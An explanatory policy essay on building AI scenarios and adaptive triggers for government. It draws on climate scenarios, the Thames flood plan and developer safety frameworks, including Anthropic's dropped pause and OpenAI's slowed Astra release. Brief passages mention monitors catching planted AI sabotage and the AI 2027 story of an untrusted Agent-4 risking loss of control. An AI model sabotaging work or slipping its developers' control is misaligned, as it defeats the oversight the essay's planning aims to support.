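| At the low end for 2030, AI only answers requests under human oversight | Agents plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision | Overtaken |
| In one scenario, disappointed investors look elsewhere | Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled from 2023 to 2025 | Unlike events so far |

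The broad expectations proved largely accurate, though most were easy to get right. "Models will keep improving", for example, would have been true at almost any rate of progress. The set also included a correct warning that a single system might become too general for anyone to evaluate in all its uses.

The most serious failure is at the low end of the capability scale. GO-Science meant the two ends to mark extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, and AI passed the lower one, where the scenario "AI Disappoints" sat, about four years early. Progress could still stall and investors could still lose interest, but AI would stall at a far higher level than the scenario describes, so a minister can no longer use it. The scenario would not have failed just because its events haven't happened, since most scenarios in any set describe things that never happen.

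The top of the scale has lasted better. It described early AGI that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts in the physical world, which is still more capable than the systems of 2026. The two scenarios with the highest capability score may therefore be more useful now than when GO-Science wrote them.

For the new set of scenarios, GO-Science reviewed the five critical uncertainties and kept them almost unchanged, but it entirely rewrote the supporting evidence, which had gone out of date. The uncertainties had lasted nearly three years, which is about as long as the minister needs.

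### Climate scenarios got solar power wrong

Defenders of AI scenarios can reply that climate researchers also misjudged technology, yet their scenarios remained useful. The price of solar power has fallen 90 percent since 2010, an average of about 14 percent a year. A modeller who assumed in 2010 that it would fall 3 percent a year would have expected a total fall of only 37 percent by 2025, leaving a price more than six times the actual one. According to Pielke, RCP8.5 was based on a mistake of this kind.

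The old scenarios survived partly because researchers could replace pieces of them. The SSP storylines are still widely used, although researchers have updated the population and income figures behind them. Many users also didn't depend on the parts that were wrong. An engineer studying how 3°C of warming would affect a river can ignore the solar panel prices assumed in the scenario.

Both points carry over to AI to some extent. GO-Science's revision kept the questions and replaced the evidence, much as climate researchers kept the storylines and replaced the numbers. The comparison is weaker on pace, because AI changes faster. The price of solar power falls 14 percent a year, or roughly a third during a 34-month design cycle. Over the same period, the time horizon grows at least 30-fold at the slowest rate in the earlier table. Climate researchers could be badly wrong about solar for a decade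 and still publish usable scenarios, but an AI team with a comparable error in its growth rate might find its scenarios out of date before publication.

AI may even make climate scenarios go out of date sooner. The research institute SEI, summarising a commentary in the journal *One Earth*, reports that AI could affect every driving force in the SSPs and quickly make the current versions obsolete.

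### Describing outcomes instead of models

Scenarios can stay current for longer if they describe outcomes rather than particular models or benchmark scores. GO-Science's 2026 set deliberately ignores advances in particular models and concentrates on outcomes by 2030, such as the tasks at which people still have an advantage over AI. A description like "AI can do most of what a remote worker does" will mean the same thing whichever company achieves it first. A scenario that defined progress by a benchmark score would age much faster. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so the chosen benchmark could stop measuring progress before a 34-month project was finished.

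This helps less than it may seem to, because an outcome described for a particular year can arrive early. The 2023 set also described outcomes for 2030, and one end of its main scale was still out of date within three years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, and Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s.

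A scenario goes out of date less quickly if it isn't tied to a date. Climate researchers already write such scenarios when they describe the world at 3°C or 4°C of warming, regardless of when it gets there. An AI team could describe a world in which AI systems complete a year's skilled work without supervision, including who uses them, what goes wrong and which defences fail. That description would still hold if the systems arrived earlier or later than expected, but not if someone unexpected controlled them.

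The minister still needs dates for her law. Going from a 40-hour week to a working year of about 2,000 hours is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, counting from November 2026, such systems would arrive in mid-2028. At the long-run rate of 6.9 months, they would arrive in early 2030. She could use the same scenario to design her inspectorate in either case, but the inspectors start work in December 2029. That is well over a year too late if the systems arrive in 2028, and only about two months early if they arrive in 2030.

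## Plans that change when a trigger is reached

The minister cannot know in 2026 whether her inspectors will start work over a year too late or two months early. She could decide now what she will do when certain evidence appears, rather than relying on either date. The fourth premise is that a government can revise its plans in this way and still act in time. Flood planners have planned this way for more than a decade.

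### Measures with a sell-by date

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for building adaptive pathways, which are plans that include several courses of action and switch between them in response to observations. The planner starts from the measures in place today and asks under what conditions each will stop working, whereas a planner building a net-zero pathway works backwards from a future date.

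The paper calls the date when a measure stops working its "sell-by date". Suppose engineers build a sea wall to cope with half a metre of sea-level rise. The wall becomes inadequate at that point in every scenario, but the sea might reach it in 2060 in one scenario and 2090 in another. The planner needs only a rough range for the date, such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

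The paper has ten steps, which reduce to five:

1. Define success in numbers, such as no more than one water shortage in ten years.
2. List the possible measures and find the sell-by date of each one in every scenario.
3. Join the measures into sequences, so that a new one takes over when the old one fails.
4. Choose the first measure, and do whatever is needed now to keep the later ones possible.
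5. Decide what to monitor, and fix the values, or triggers, at which the plan changes.

The team tried this on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They estimated that current policy would be enough for about 30 years and that small improvements would add another ten. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres in spring, which the existing infrastructure allows, would work until 2050–2060. A rise of 60 centimetres would work until 2070–2090, and a rise of 1.1 metres until after 2100, at a much higher cost. The government can postpone the largest rise as long as planning rules keep it possible.

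These dates depend heavily on the first step. If the Dutch accept one shortage in ten years, current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a measure works, let alone when it will stop working. AI planners have this problem from the start because developers still disagree about what to measure.

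Most measures take time to put in place, so the trigger must come at least that long before the sell-by date. Planners must also be able to tell when the trigger has been reached. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a trend is hard to detect, while sea level and land use change gradually and are easier to follow.

### The Thames plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the Thames in 2012. The agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes the plan as the first British strategy to make recommendations for tidal flooding across a range of possible climate futures. The defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates that the agency closes when a tide could spill over the walls upstream.

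The Environment Agency checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, moved two of the main deadlines. The table compares the old and new dates, using the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
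| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or improve the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The last deadline did not change because sea level had risen about as fast as the plan expected, according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). The upstream deadline moved because of how often the agency was closing the barrier. Brand and Haigh explain that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. With higher walls upstream, the agency can leave the gates open for more high tides. The decision on the barrier's future moved because planning and approval needed more time than first estimated.

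The closure limit is an average over several years because the number of closures varies widely from year to year. The agency has closed the barrier little more than 221 times since 1982, and 50 of those closures were in the winter of 2013–14. The other years averaged about four. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off decades early. Averaging prevents such false alarms, but it also delays the warning when the change is real.

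Keeping options open also ties up land, which is in very high demand along the estuary. The plan has seven options for the barrier, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* states that the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one. The same document sets the heights to which owners must raise their defences and says that these will not change even if the deadlines do. A government planning for AI could similarly fix what must be in place at a given level of capability and let the date change.

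On 6 August 2026, the agency updated its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page with a summary of its latest review, which marks 15 years of monitoring. That month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The agency was using the gates more often than expected, and a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that the barrier is wearing faster and that the cost could be at least £20 billion, up from earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion.

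With a 30-year lead time, a barrier needed in 2070 requires a decision by 2040, as in the plan. If the barrier is needed in 2060, the decision is due by 2030, and if it is needed in 2050, the decision was due in 2020. Ministers may therefore have missed the decision point, even though experts review the plan every five years and the hazard rises by only millimetres a year. The regular reviews did reveal the growing number of closures, however, and the agency still has several options and has identified possible sites. A single fixed design from 2012 would have left London worse prepared.

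The Thames case also suggests monitoring the condition of safeguards, since sea level changed as expected and the problem was wear on the barrier. A government that tracked only AI capabilities could miss a decline in its own safeguards. If monitors used to catch 99 percent of planted sabotage attempts and now catch 95 percent, that drop could be a trigger regardless of capability scores.

### How early the trigger has to be

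Capability that grows exponentially needs an earlier trigger than intuition suggests. Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months and a measure has a lead time of *L* months. If the government starts when the capability reaches *T*, then by the time the measure is in effect, the capability has grown to *T* × 2^(*L*/*D*). For this to be no higher than the danger threshold *C*, the trigger must be at

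*T* = *C* × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

Suppose, for illustration, that capability is measured by time horizon and that systems become dangerous without inspection once they can complete 160-hour tasks, about a working month. With a lead time of 12 months and a doubling time of 3 months, the time horizon doubles four times while the government prepares, so the trigger must be set at 160 / 2⁴ = 10 hours. With a doubling time of 7 months, it can be set at about 49 hours. The middle column below uses METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time.

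| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 hours | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 36 months | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 4.5 hours |

The best models can now finish tasks of about 40 hours. They have passed every trigger in the bottom row, so a licensing law that takes three years would come too late at any of these doubling times. For a measure that takes a year, models have already passed the trigger if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and will reach it in about two months if the doubling time is 7 months.

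Overestimating the doubling time is more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose the minister assumes 7 months and sets the trigger at 49 hours, but the true figure is 3 months. Models then go from 49 to 160 hours in about five months, and her measure, which takes a year to prepare, is seven months late. If she assumes 3 months and the true figure is 7, she starts when models reach 10 hours and is ready 16 months early. She then pays inspectors who have little to do, and perhaps burdens companies with rules they don't yet need. Sarma and colleagues warn that the downsides of acting early are easy to underrate because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. For dangerous capabilities, though, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines.

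### When capability jumps or tests run late

The formula assumes smooth growth, but outsiders see capability only when a developer releases or discloses a model. Suppose the trigger is 10 hours, the best known model is at 9, and the next one is at 36. If that figure then doubles every 3 months, models will reach 160 hours in about six and a half months, a little over half the time the measure needs.

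A planner can allow for a jump by dividing the trigger by the largest jump she expects. To be safe against a fourfold jump, she has to lower the 10-hour trigger to 2.5 hours. Each doubling of the allowance halves the trigger and makes a false start more likely. A 10-hour trigger can't help against a jump of 16-fold or more, because a model just below 10 hours could be followed by one already at the danger threshold.

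Slow measurement has the same effect as a longer lead time. If testers need 3 months to get access to a model, test it and publish the result, the exponent becomes −(*L* + 3)/*D*. With a doubling time of 3 months, this lowers the trigger from 10 hours to 5.

Measurement error can also make it unclear whether a trigger has been reached. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 5.3 to 66 hours, so a government with a 10-hour trigger could not have said with any confidence whether that model had passed it. Waiting for a clearer result on the next model would have used up part of the warning time. Acting only when the lower end of the range passes the trigger would be slower still, while acting as soon as the upper end passes it would be safer but bring more false alarms.

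### Doing the slow part first

The minister can also shorten the lead time. Most of her three years goes on passing a law, hiring people and writing test procedures, none of which has to wait for a trigger. If Parliament has already given her the power to license models, for use only once the trigger is reached, and a small inspectorate is already running, activating the full regime might take three months. This is like securing land along the Thames before deciding where to build.

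Even so, preparations must be finished before the trigger is reached. With a lead time of three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger for the 160-hour threshold is 90 hours, which models would reach around the end of March 2027. No government is likely to pass the law and set up an inspectorate by then. If the danger instead begins at 2,000 hours, a working year, the trigger is about 1,120 hours, and the minister has until roughly April 2028 to prepare. With a doubling time of 7 months, she has about three years.

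The fourth premise therefore holds for measures a government has prepared in advance, and only when the danger is far enough away to leave time to prepare them. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about jobs. A government can wait for layoffs before it pays extra unemployment benefit, but the benefit system and the retraining programmes take years to build, so it has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

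### The triggers developers set for themselves

The closest AI equivalent of adaptive pathways is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer describes dangerous capability levels and what it will do when a model reaches them. These frameworks are voluntary, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that they were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

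Companies have an advantage over governments because a developer can withhold its own model the day test results arrive. This measure needs almost no lead time, so the trigger can be very close to the danger threshold. This works only for dangers that begin with release. A model can also cause harm while employees use it internally or after someone steals it, and protection against theft takes months to build.

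Two decisions in 2026 show how far such triggers bind the companies that set them.

### Anthropic gives up its pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In form, this was a complete trigger, with a condition and a response.

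On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops that commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of them. It also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and quotes a board member who preferred not to be tied "to the mast".

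Anthropic's reasons included "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Capability thresholds had also turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

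Whether the argument about competitors is right depends on how the others react. Suppose three developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a fourth, more careful one has a 2 percent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 16 percent. If the careful developer stops and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to about 14 percent. If the others relax their standards and their risk rises to 6 percent each, the total rises to about 17 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if the others' risk rises above about 5.6 percent each. Their risk might also fall, if the pause shamed them into more caution or prompted governments to act. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

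Anthropic changed the rule it had fixed in advance, so it never had to find out whether it would obey it. The company can reply that its policy had always committed it to regular updates. Haasnoot and colleagues also provide for a complete reassessment when a plan's assumptions are clearly no longer valid, which was arguably true of Anthropic's hope that the industry would agree on the risks. But when the Environment Agency reassessed its plan, it brought deadlines forward and did not change the height of the walls. Anthropic removed the planned response, partly because it had become burdensome, even though a commitment is supposed to matter when it is hard to keep.

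In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from laboratories as worthless. The latter view goes too far, since a company can keep some promises and drop others. Still, it is fair to conclude that a government should not rely on a developer's own trigger as a step in a plan unless something outside the company stops the company from changing or dropping it.

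### OpenAI slows a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity, and the highest threshold is "critical". In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model's release because of cyber concerns.

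Here an existing threshold does seem to have affected what the company did. OpenAI also acted when it could not *rule out* that Astra had passed the threshold, rather than waiting for proof. That is a sensible way to deal with measurement error, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. But the threshold did not stop the release. By September, Fortune (2026) was describing Astra as the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the critical threshold, meaning it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI limited the release and added safeguards, including what its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a model that fails a blocking one should not be used even inside the company.

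A rule set in advance therefore governed part of this decision. The framework ties the company's precautions to the risks a model presents, so a finding that Astra might be critical called for stricter precautions.

It is less clear whether a rule also determined that those precautions were good enough for a limited release. OpenAI may have set a pass mark before it tested them, or senior staff may have judged the results sufficient afterwards. Outsiders could tell which happened only if OpenAI published the pass mark before testing.

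The difference matters for predicting what OpenAI will do when the safeguards fall short and a rival is about to launch. With Astra, the company paused only some of its work and said it would eventually release the model. Anthropic's original pledge would be much harder to keep, because it could have required a pause with no end date.

The two cases suggest that a developer is more likely to keep to a trigger when the required response is modest. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, while OpenAI slowed a model, added safeguards and went ahead with a limited release. Two cases are little evidence, however, and a response that is easy for a company to carry out may not be enough to keep the public safe.

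### Trip wires and reassessments

Sarma and colleagues appear to give contradictory advice about triggers. They recommend concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI systems that can complete several-week software projects on their own, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they also caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, and against "pre-committing to specific responses".

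The two pieces of advice are compatible because the recommended triggers start a review, while the trip wires would start an action. When AI can finish projects of several weeks, a planner should revise any scenario that assumed slow progress, but the trigger doesn't determine what to do next. Sarma and colleagues argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds supports this argument.

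They also observe that AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. They take this as a reason to be wary of trip wires, but it could equally be a reason to want them, since governments that had committed to nothing did very little. Some of those milestones probably deserved no response, because a model that passes a law exam is not especially dangerous. The record is therefore at least as strong evidence that people are bad at choosing thresholds as that they are bad at acting on them.

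A review also takes time, so under the lead-time rule its trigger must be set earlier. Suppose a measure takes 12 months to put in place and the doubling time is 3.6 months. An automatic trigger can be set at 16 hours. If the government first spends six months on a review, the total delay is 18 months, or five doublings, and the trigger must be set at 160 / 32 = 5 hours. The evidence of danger is weaker then, so the review is more likely to end without a decision. Sarma and colleagues' example, projects of two working weeks, would come very late by this measure, because 80 hours is only one doubling short of 160.

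A government can avoid some of this delay by making the first response automatic and temporary. The law might require a developer to wait 90 days before releasing any model that reaches the trigger, while inspectors examine it. The hold would then end unless the regulator extended it. A false alarm would delay a release by only three months, and a dangerous model would not reach the public during the review. The hold would not stop the developer from using the model internally or rivals abroad from releasing theirs, so it suits dangers that come from wide access better than those that come from AI research itself.

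It also matters who can cancel the response. Anthropic would have been the one harmed by its pause, and it also had the power to rewrite the rule that required it. A legislature may face the same pressure from competitors abroad, but it has to pass another law to repeal its rules, while a company only has to publish a new version of its policy. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

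## Whether keeping the two apart improves decisions

Writing scenarios without policy, agreeing on a target and setting triggers would take a lot of officials' time. The minister could instead ask one team for a single account of the next five years that includes her licensing law, and decide whether she liked the result. According to the fifth premise, she would decide better if her officials kept the description of the world apart from the plan.

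There is little good evidence either way. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that there are at least 23 distinct ways to build scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. Many scholars distrust experiments on scenario planning because a laboratory removes the complexity that planners face. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that researchers can still test parts of the process.

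### Experiments with scenarios

The earliest experiments were about overconfidence. Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate an uncertain quantity. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop, summarises studies in which people's ranges should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time but missed it 5 to 50 percent of the time.

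In a 1993 study by the management scholar Paul Schoemaker, business students estimated quantities such as a company's market share and gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the true values. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which indicates less confidence. But there was no control group, so they might have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and found the opposite. Psychology students who had read at least one scenario were more confident in their long-range forecasts of quantities such as world population than students who had read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the results may differ because only the second study had a control group, or because the business students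 knew more about their subject.

Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager with this bias might approve a plan with a 70 percent chance of success but reject one with a 30 percent chance of failure. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found less of this bias among 252 graduate management students after scenario planning. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, so part of the improvement may only reflect that they liked the method.

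Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts instead of students, in three workshops at American transport agencies. Executives, government planners and others judged real investments in roads, ports and railways over the next 30 years. They gave their judgements before each workshop and again after hearing about all the scenarios. In the first two workshops, they also gave them after their group had worked through one scenario. By the end of the second workshop, held for an ocean port, the experts had changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence had barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

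After seeing only one scenario, the experts tended to change their opinions in the direction it favoured. When they changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47 percent for all investments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall. The method partly guarantees this result, because each expert's own vote helped decide which investments counted as useful, but the result is still a reason not to show an official only one scenario. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely as the average to change a judgement.

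The third workshop is the most directly relevant to planning. Twenty-seven experts recommended how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, choosing among options that ranged from specific projects to a general pot of money. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65 percent before they saw the scenarios to 50 percent afterwards. This suggests that considering several futures makes people more willing to keep their options open, as the Thames planners did. But this workshop had no control group either, and the questionnaire described how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

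*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), a more recent laboratory study, used a business game that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to it. The effect was weaker among players who had done very well with the old strategy. If the same is true of officials, scenarios will help least in departments with a long record of success.

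The largest trial, reported in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025), found that evaluating scenarios had no measurable effect on the accuracy, bias or overconfidence of forecasts. The researchers surveyed 6,594 American firms over five years and paid them for accurate forecasts of their sales in the next quarter. Only 18 percent of the forecasts came within 10 percent of the actual figure. In two of the ten rounds, the researchers asked a random selection of firms to evaluate different scenarios before answering. The firms had six employees on average, and an owner spending a few minutes on next quarter's sales is in a very different position from a department drafting a law. But the trial was large and randomised, and the researchers could check every forecast, so it is good evidence that a quick exercise with scenarios does not make people better forecasters.

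None of these studies tests the fifth premise. They compare people who used scenarios with people who did not, or the same people before and after using them. A test would have to give everyone the same information and vary only whether the policies were mixed in with the description of the world. The University of Twente's *The science of success* (2018) describes what may be the nearest attempt, an experiment with about 70 master's students on business roadmaps, which resemble pathways. But it tested how scenario analysis affected the strategic options the students came up with. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of keeping scenarios and roadmaps apart.

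### Why detailed stories are convincing

Some critics of climate scenarios think detailed storylines make overconfidence worse. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making points to the "availability" heuristic, by which people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine it. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen.

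Suppose an adviser tells the minister that by 2030 a criminal group will download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards, break into a hospital network and force several wards to close. If each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24 percent.

A second adviser says only that a cyberattack using AI will force hospital wards to close by 2030. That includes the first adviser's story and every other way it could happen, such as an attack by a foreign state using its own model. If the other ways add 16 percentage points, the total is 40 percent. The detailed story can't be more likely than the general statement that includes it, but people often think it is, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Professionals make it too. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference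 how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those who read that the break would follow a Soviet invasion of Poland thought it more likely than those who read only about the break.

A minister convinced by the first adviser might put all her effort into restricting open-weight models. Even if the restrictions worked perfectly, 16 of the 40 percentage points of risk would remain.

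Schoemaker thought planners could use the fallacy to counteract another bias. People who are too confident that tomorrow will resemble today may take other futures more seriously after reading a vivid story about one. But nobody knows whether the two biases will cancel out. A reader who finds three stories equally vivid might give each a 50 percent chance, which is impossible if only one can come true. Schneider warned in 2001 that leaving probabilities out of the stories doesn't prevent this.

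Calling a story "plausible" doesn't help much either. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked 264 British and other English-speaking graduates for high and low values of future Covid deaths and house prices. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" and a third "surprising". For house prices, the plausible range was only about a fifth wider than the probable one, and for Covid deaths the two did not differ reliably. The surprising range for house prices was about twice as wide as the plausible one. In a follow-up questionnaire, people interpreted "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way.

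The participants were members of an online panel, not planners, and they had only a brief training session. Still, the result suggests that a definition may not stop readers from treating scenarios as forecasts. The distinction between a plausible future and a likely one is clear in the IPCC's glossary, but many educated readers don't seem to make it. Scenario writers who want wider ranges should probably ask their experts for surprising outcomes.

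### What officials do with scenarios

There is even less evidence from inside governments. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Officials presumably find them useful, but demand doesn't show that the tests changed any policy, and GO-Science has an interest in reporting that people use its work. Departments could provide better evidence with little extra work by recording each policy before and after the test, with the reason for any change.

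Other governments have run similar exercises. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with participants from government, universities and business. This again shows that officials are interested, but not whether they decided anything differently afterwards.

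Climate and energy planners have used scenarios for much longer, and their experience is discouraging. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making observes that many users of energy projections, such as the International Energy Agency's, ignore the accompanying cautions and treat the numbers as predictions. Readers of RCP8.5 and of the net-zero roadmap made the same mistake.

This may be evidence that the distinction matters, since people who missed it drew the wrong conclusions. It is at least as good evidence that publishing the distinction doesn't make people use it. To help, the separation probably has to affect what officials do in a planning exercise, not just what they read in a report's introduction.

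### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the story with dated events and two endings, combines scenarios and pathways, which climate researchers try to keep apart. At the turning point, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold, without knowing whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and risk losing its lead, and each choice leads to a different ending.

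The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, calls *AI 2027* "a descriptive forecast". *AI 2027* was therefore meant as a forecast rather than a scenario, so it is fair to judge it by the accuracy of its dates.

It is harder to say how much confidence to place in the rest of the story. The AI Futures Project accepts that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, and that even their best guess may not be very likely. The chance that events will follow any one detailed course exactly is close to zero. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making makes this point about climate scenarios and recommends assigning probabilities to ranges of possible futures instead. For *AI 2027*, one could estimate how likely AI is to automate most AI research by 2030, whichever company does it first.

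JD Vance, the American vice-president, told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the story.

The lead author later moved the forecast date from about 2027 to about 2030, which weakens the original forecast but hardly affects the choice at the turning point. A company with a powerful system it doesn't trust and a rival close behind would face the same dilemma in 2030. Because the story ties the dilemma to a date, a reader who hears that the date has slipped may dismiss the dilemma too. Publishing the dilemma separately as an undated scenario would have avoided this risk.

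But far fewer people might have read a version that separated forecast from choice. A definite year and a continuous plot make a story easy to remember and discuss, and five policy-free scenarios with scores from 1 to 5 are unlikely to attract as much attention. If an author mainly wants politicians to take a danger seriously, combining forecast and choice may be worth the confusion it causes. It probably isn't worth it for a minister who already takes the danger seriously and has to choose between measures.

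### Leaving out the choice that matters

RAND's review gives a good reason to doubt that separation helps decision-makers at all. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have long underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. A scenario without policy has the same fault by design. If officials give a minister five scenarios in which Britain does nothing new, she learns what might happen but not how her decisions could change it.

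Supporters of separation can reply that the scenarios are only the first step. Officials then add the minister's policy to each future and work out what it would change, as in the stress test of a rule on inspecting models before release. This reply is sound in principle, but officials who are short of time may never get to the second step. Sarma and colleagues say that planners rarely make good use of forecasts unless somebody senior insists on it, and the same is probably true of scenarios. A single story that includes the policy at least answers the minister's question.

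The conditional forecasts recommended as a remedy would give the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if the licensing law passes and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two figures can be a badly misleading measure of the law's effect, because governments are more likely to pass such laws when the danger is already high.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress alarms Parliament, which makes the law much more likely to pass. The law cuts the chance of an accident by a quarter at either speed.

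| AI progress | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an accident with the law | Chance of an accident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Slow | 20% | 3% | 4% |

Of 100 such futures, 50 have fast progress and 50 have slow. The law passes in 40 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones. Those 50 futures contain 6.3 accidents on average, a rate of 12.6 percent. The 50 futures without the law, most of which are slow, contain 3.6, or 7.2 percent. A forecaster who answered both questions perfectly would therefore report a higher risk with the law than without it, and the minister might drop a law that would have made people safer at either speed.

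She can avoid the mistake by asking for separate conditional forecasts for fast and slow progress, as in the table. If she then gives the two speeds equal weight, the law reduces the overall risk from 12 percent to 9 percent. This is probably the best argument for the fifth premise. Scenarios that leave out the policy let her compare forecasts with and without it while holding the rest of the world constant, which she can't do with a single story that already includes the law. The difference between the forecasts then reflects the policy rather than the circumstances in which governments tend to adopt it.

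Conditional forecasts have other weaknesses that scenarios don't fix. If the law passes, nobody will find out whether the forecast for a world without it was right, so forecasters get feedback on only half their answers. Forecasters are also not very good at predicting AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours scenario planning for AI, cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament in which forecasters on the Metaculus platform only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis rated Metaculus more favourably but also found that questions about AI are unusually hard.

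Officials can save effort by starting with the decision. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Granger Morgan advises analysts to ask first whether a different prediction would change what the decision-maker does. If it would, but nobody can predict precisely enough, he suggests looking for a decision that works in many futures or one made in stages. Convergence Analysis similarly proposes testing a strategy in several scenarios before forecasting. If the strategy works in some and fails in others, forecasters can concentrate on which group is more likely.

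In this approach, scenarios and forecasts serve different purposes, but officials need both. CFG also advises governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. This answers much of RAND's objection, provided officials bring the two together before the minister decides.

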